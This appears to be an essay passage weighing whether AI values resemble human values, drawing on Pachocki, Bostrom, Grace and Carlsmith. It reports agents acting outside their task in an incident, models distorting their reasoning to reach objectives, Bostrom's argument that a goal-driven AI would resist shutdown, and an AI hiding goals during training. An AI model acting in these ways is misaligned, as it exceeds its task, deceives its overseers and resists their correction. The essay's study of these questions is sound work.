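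People rely on this assumption all the time. If you tell a new colleague not to read customers' letters, you expect them to leave customers' email alone too, because you would take that step yourself and your colleague has the same kind of mind. When an AI learns a rule, we can't justify the same expectation by pointing to a shared brain plan.

Pachocki's example is an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took actions outside their task. They kept to a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This shows that the agents generalised badly, but not that they did so in an inhuman way, since people can also keep one moral rule while breaking others.

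The argument removes one reason to expect AI to resemble us, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that it won't. Training on human text is a different reason to expect a resemblance. A model is trained on many examples of people applying old rules to new cases, and it may have learned how they do it. Chatbots follow kinds of instructions that they never saw in training, even in other languages when their examples of following instructions were in English. We would expect roughly the same behavior from a person who understood the instructions.

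Pachocki accepts that developers can use what a model has learned from text, either by choosing the text carefully or by steering the model towards a well-behaved character, as in the persona selection model. He doubts the results will last. If further training rewards a model for achieving very hard objectives, it may learn to distort its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. He thinks another company's model probably did this in recent cybersecurity incidents. This kind of motivated reasoning is very common in people, so a model could move away from human values through a familiar human process.

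The order of training therefore matters. Text gives a model a humanlike starting point, and later rewards can move it away from that point. The change can also be for the better. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But he adds that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise, so they have to find out by testing.

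*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This criticism applies less to Pachocki, who points to specific incidents and to specific weaknesses of current training. If those weaknesses disappeared, he would have less reason to worry, even though AI would still have a different origin from people.

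### Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill

The most important way a mind could be alien is in its values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to us because we judge by the differences we see among people, but Bostrom says they are "close neighbors" among all possible minds. If their brains lay side by side, you might not be able to tell whose was whose, and a microscope would show the same layers and types of neuron.

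Similar brains are weak evidence of similar values, just as they are weak evidence of similar ability. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that a seemingly small difference can have profound effects, and Betley's model became malicious without any change in its architecture.

Bostrom's better argument compares motives directly. An alien that evolved would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring, and a social alien might also care about loyalty and its reputation. Arendt and Hill presumably cared about most of these. An AI needn't care about any of them. Its only ultimate goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. That AI's motives would differ from Arendt's much more than Hill's did.

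Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any ultimate goal, and he warns in a footnote that this doesn't make every combination easy to build. But he also predicts that engineers will find it easier to create an AI with a simple goal than one with humanlike values.

That prediction was reasonable if engineers were going to write goals by hand, since "count the sand" takes one line to write. It is less convincing for systems that learn from examples. Yudkowsky has suggested the task of copying a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. Pope replies that there are roughly no examples of anybody doing this, but a great many of people acting on ordinary human values. With current methods, a model learns a behaviour more easily when it has more examples of it, even if that behaviour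 is much harder to describe. Training that rewards a single score instead favours goals that are easy to describe, so the outcome depends on how much of each kind of training a developer uses.

Even a very strange goal can lead to familiar behaviour. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to stay in existence and keep its goal from changing, since both make success more likely. An agent with the goal of counting grains of sand would resist being switched off, much as a person would, but only because nobody else could be relied on to finish the count. An observer might wrongly conclude that it feared death.

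### How far apart can values safely be?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that human values fill a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after thinking for a long time, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. If an AI's values were inside that region, a future run by the AI would be no worse, on average, than one run by other people. Grace also argues that nobody has shown that the distance between the values an AI learns and the ones its trainers wanted will be too large.

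She also gives reasons to think it could be small. People seem to learn many of their values from examples. If AI systems do too, their errors might be about as large as the differences between people, and more data should reduce those errors.

This is the familiar-range view applied to values, and Grace defends it against Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued that leaving out one thing can ruin everything. For example, an AI that understood all human values except our dislike of boredom might create a future that repeated one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look human, but programs trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a philosopher listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from a huge number of examples makes smaller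 and less conspicuous errors.

But learning what is typical is different from searching for what is best. A face generator only has to produce an ordinary face. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues instead searched for pictures that an image-recognition network would classify with the greatest confidence. The network recognised ordinary photographs well, but the search found patterns that looked like static or abstract designs to people and that the network classified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.

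Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it considered enough plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They use the example to argue that searching hard for a simple target doesn't make a system scheme. That seems right, but the system would still fail patients who need operations.

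Whether a small *d* is harmless therefore depends on how hard the AI searches. Grace suggests that companies may avoid systems that pursue one goal to extremes, because the system's errors would hurt even the company that owned it. She also allows that an AI might hide goals of its own during training, in which case *d* could be any size. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think that existing work answers her points, or that a slightly different version of the argument for danger avoids them.

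Nobody can currently measure *d*. Judging by their survey answers, chatbots may be inside the human region on each question but outside it when the answers are taken together. But survey answers don't show how a system would act if it had much more power than any respondent has ever had.

### Would the same argument condemn other people?

Grace asks whether AI systems' values might be close enough to ours, and Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks whether people's values are close enough to one another's. A common argument for the danger of AI is that two sets of values can agree in ordinary life but diverge when somebody pursues them to extremes. The argument doesn't require the values to differ by any minimum amount, so it seems to apply to people too.

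One of Carlsmith's examples is the difference between classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. With some invented numbers, we can see how they agree now and disagree later:

| Outcome | Pleasure | Suffering | Classical score | Negative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world today | 100 | 60 | 40 | −60 |
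| The same world after curing a painful disease | 105 | 50 | 55 | −50 |
| A galaxy of bliss with some toothache | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999,900 | −100 |
| An empty galaxy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian could be friends who read the same books and give to the same charities. Both would want to cure a disease, but each one's favourite outcome is the other's least favourite. Carlsmith has friends who wouldn't mind repeating a perfect moment for ever, which on Yudkowsky's account would destroy nearly all value.

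Carlsmith describes the reply that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Without it, the argument implies that you would have to distrust even your future self, since you might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Only you at this exact moment would be fit to control the future.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many people would use absolute power far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. If so, values don't have to match exactly, and anyone who uses the argument against AI has to say how large a difference is too large, which Grace also wants to know. But the comparison doesn't show that AI systems are as close to us as other people are. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and Carlsmith asks whether these similarities are enough to keep their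 values from diverging at the extremes.

The comparison also shows how much of the predicted danger depends on assuming that one agent controls everything. People with different values live together partly because nobody has that much power. A commenter on the essay noted that every newborn has different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, yet hardly anyone thinks they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter added that AI systems could be much worse to live alongside if they were warlike or united against humans. Carlsmith agrees that a balance of power isn't enough if all the powerful agents are indifferent to people. Grace expects incentives to work less well on an AI that is more capable than the people trying to restrain it.

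AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* treats differences in human values as a separate reason for concern about AI. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient machines for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss. An AI that faithfully served either of them could bring about such a future, even if its own values were within the human range.
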